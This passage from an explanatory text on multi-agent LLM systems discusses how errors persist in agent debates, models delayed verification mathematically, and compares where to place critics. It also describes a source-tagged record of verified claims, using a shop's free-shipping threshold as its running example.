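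Errors were also common in successful debates, with 91.2% of a sample of 500 containing at least one. A wrong framing of the problem persisted in 8% of these debates and in 60% of the failed ones. Part of that gap is true by definition, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer must have left some error uncorrected. But the agents made reasoning errors at the same rate in both groups (35%), so Pitre and colleagues have good reason to focus on recovering from errors rather than preventing every first mistake.

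### Does a late correction make things worse?

A correction that arrives late may respond to a draft that has since changed. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies this with a mathematical model. In its simplest form, the error $e_t$ in round $t$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \alpha\,e_{t-\ell},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction and $\ell$ is the delay in rounds. With no delay and $\alpha = 0.5$, the error halves every round. With a delay of five rounds, the correction keeps responding to the original error after the error has gone. Starting from 1, the error reaches 0 after two rounds and −2 after six, and the swings keep growing. To be stable at that delay, $\alpha$ must stay below about 0.285.

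In the title of the paper's first version, published in June 2026, Itkin claimed that delayed verification destabilises agents' beliefs. The September revision is more cautious because the experiment with real questions does not show this. Three agents discussed 400 factual questions while a verifier commented on either their current answers or their answers from five rounds earlier. The experiment was inconclusive about whether the delay made errors fluctuate more or less. The share of correct answers with and without the delay differed by about one percentage point, which could be chance.

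The model also fits specification errors poorly. A threshold, for example, is either inclusive or exclusive, so a late correction cannot overshoot it. Delay matters in practice because more work depends on the error by the time somebody finds it. Xie and colleagues report that correcting an error at step 2, 4 or 6 of a workflow left 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work based on it, respectively. That increase is almost built into the measure, which counts the faulty work produced before the correction. The result shows that late corrections leave more work to redo, but not that they fail more often.

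### Where to put the checks

If every critic has the original request, more than one of them can catch an error in the specification. Suppose a critic with the request catches 80 of every 100 specification errors. The table shows how many errors get through if critics miss them independently, and how many get through if every critic overlooks the same 10.

| Critics that see the request | Errors missed, independent critics | Errors missed, 10 shared by all |
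|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 4 | 11 |
| Three | 1 | 10 |

The second critic makes a large difference in both columns, but the third adds little if the critics share blind spots. An 80% catch rate is optimistic for omissions. If each critic caught only 20% of them, roughly as Song's reviewers did, three independent critics would still miss 51 of 100. Each critic should therefore fill in the requirements checklist described earlier.

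The request can also go out of date. If the owner answers a question about discounts halfway through, every later critic needs that answer too, or it may reject work that correctly follows the answer. Giving the request to more critics also creates more chances for one of them to invent a requirement.

If a team can do only one careful check, the specification is the best place for it, because everything else depends on the specification and almost nothing has to be redone if an error is found there. But an early check can't replace a late one, because it can't find programming mistakes made afterward or flaws that appear only in the results.

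Keeping a record of verified claims can stop later agents from treating a guess as a fact. Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record, sends back those that contradict it, and marks the rest as unverified or, in stricter modes, looks them up. In tests with planted falsehoods, 89% to 94% of the final results were free of the planted claim, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest mode used 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result as self-review.

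The program had to block false claims to make a difference. When the experimenters let it only detect them, just 3.1% of the results were clean, about the same as with no protection (2.2%). The tests were easier than the shop owner's case in one respect, because the program could look claims up in a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, whereas no knowledge base contains what the shop owner meant by "over 50".

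Such a record can also protect an error. If it lists "shipping is free from 50 euros" as confirmed because a critic approved the specification, it will block any agent that says otherwise. The record should therefore give the source of each claim as well as its status:

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Orders over 50 euros ship free | request | stated by the owner |
| An order of exactly 50 euros ships free | specification | approved by a critic, not in the request |
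| A member with a 30-euro order pays 2.50 | request | tested, passed |
| The threshold applies before discounts | specification | assumption, owner not asked |

When the sources are visible, it is clear that an agent added the second row. Viva La Vida's library did not include sources for its lemmas, so later provers could not tell that some came from refutations.

A final comparison with the request catches errors from any earlier stage, including those that arose between two correct checks. If the critic took its test orders from the request, it would expect a charge of 5.00 for an order of exactly 50 euros, but the program returns 0.00.

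The correction then has to go to the right agent. If the final critic sends its complaint to the programmer, who changes `>=` to `>`, the program no longer matches the specification. The program's critic will reject it, the old test at 50 euros will fail, and the programmer may change it back. The pipeline has to correct the specification first, then the tests and the program, and rerun every check that relied on the old threshold.
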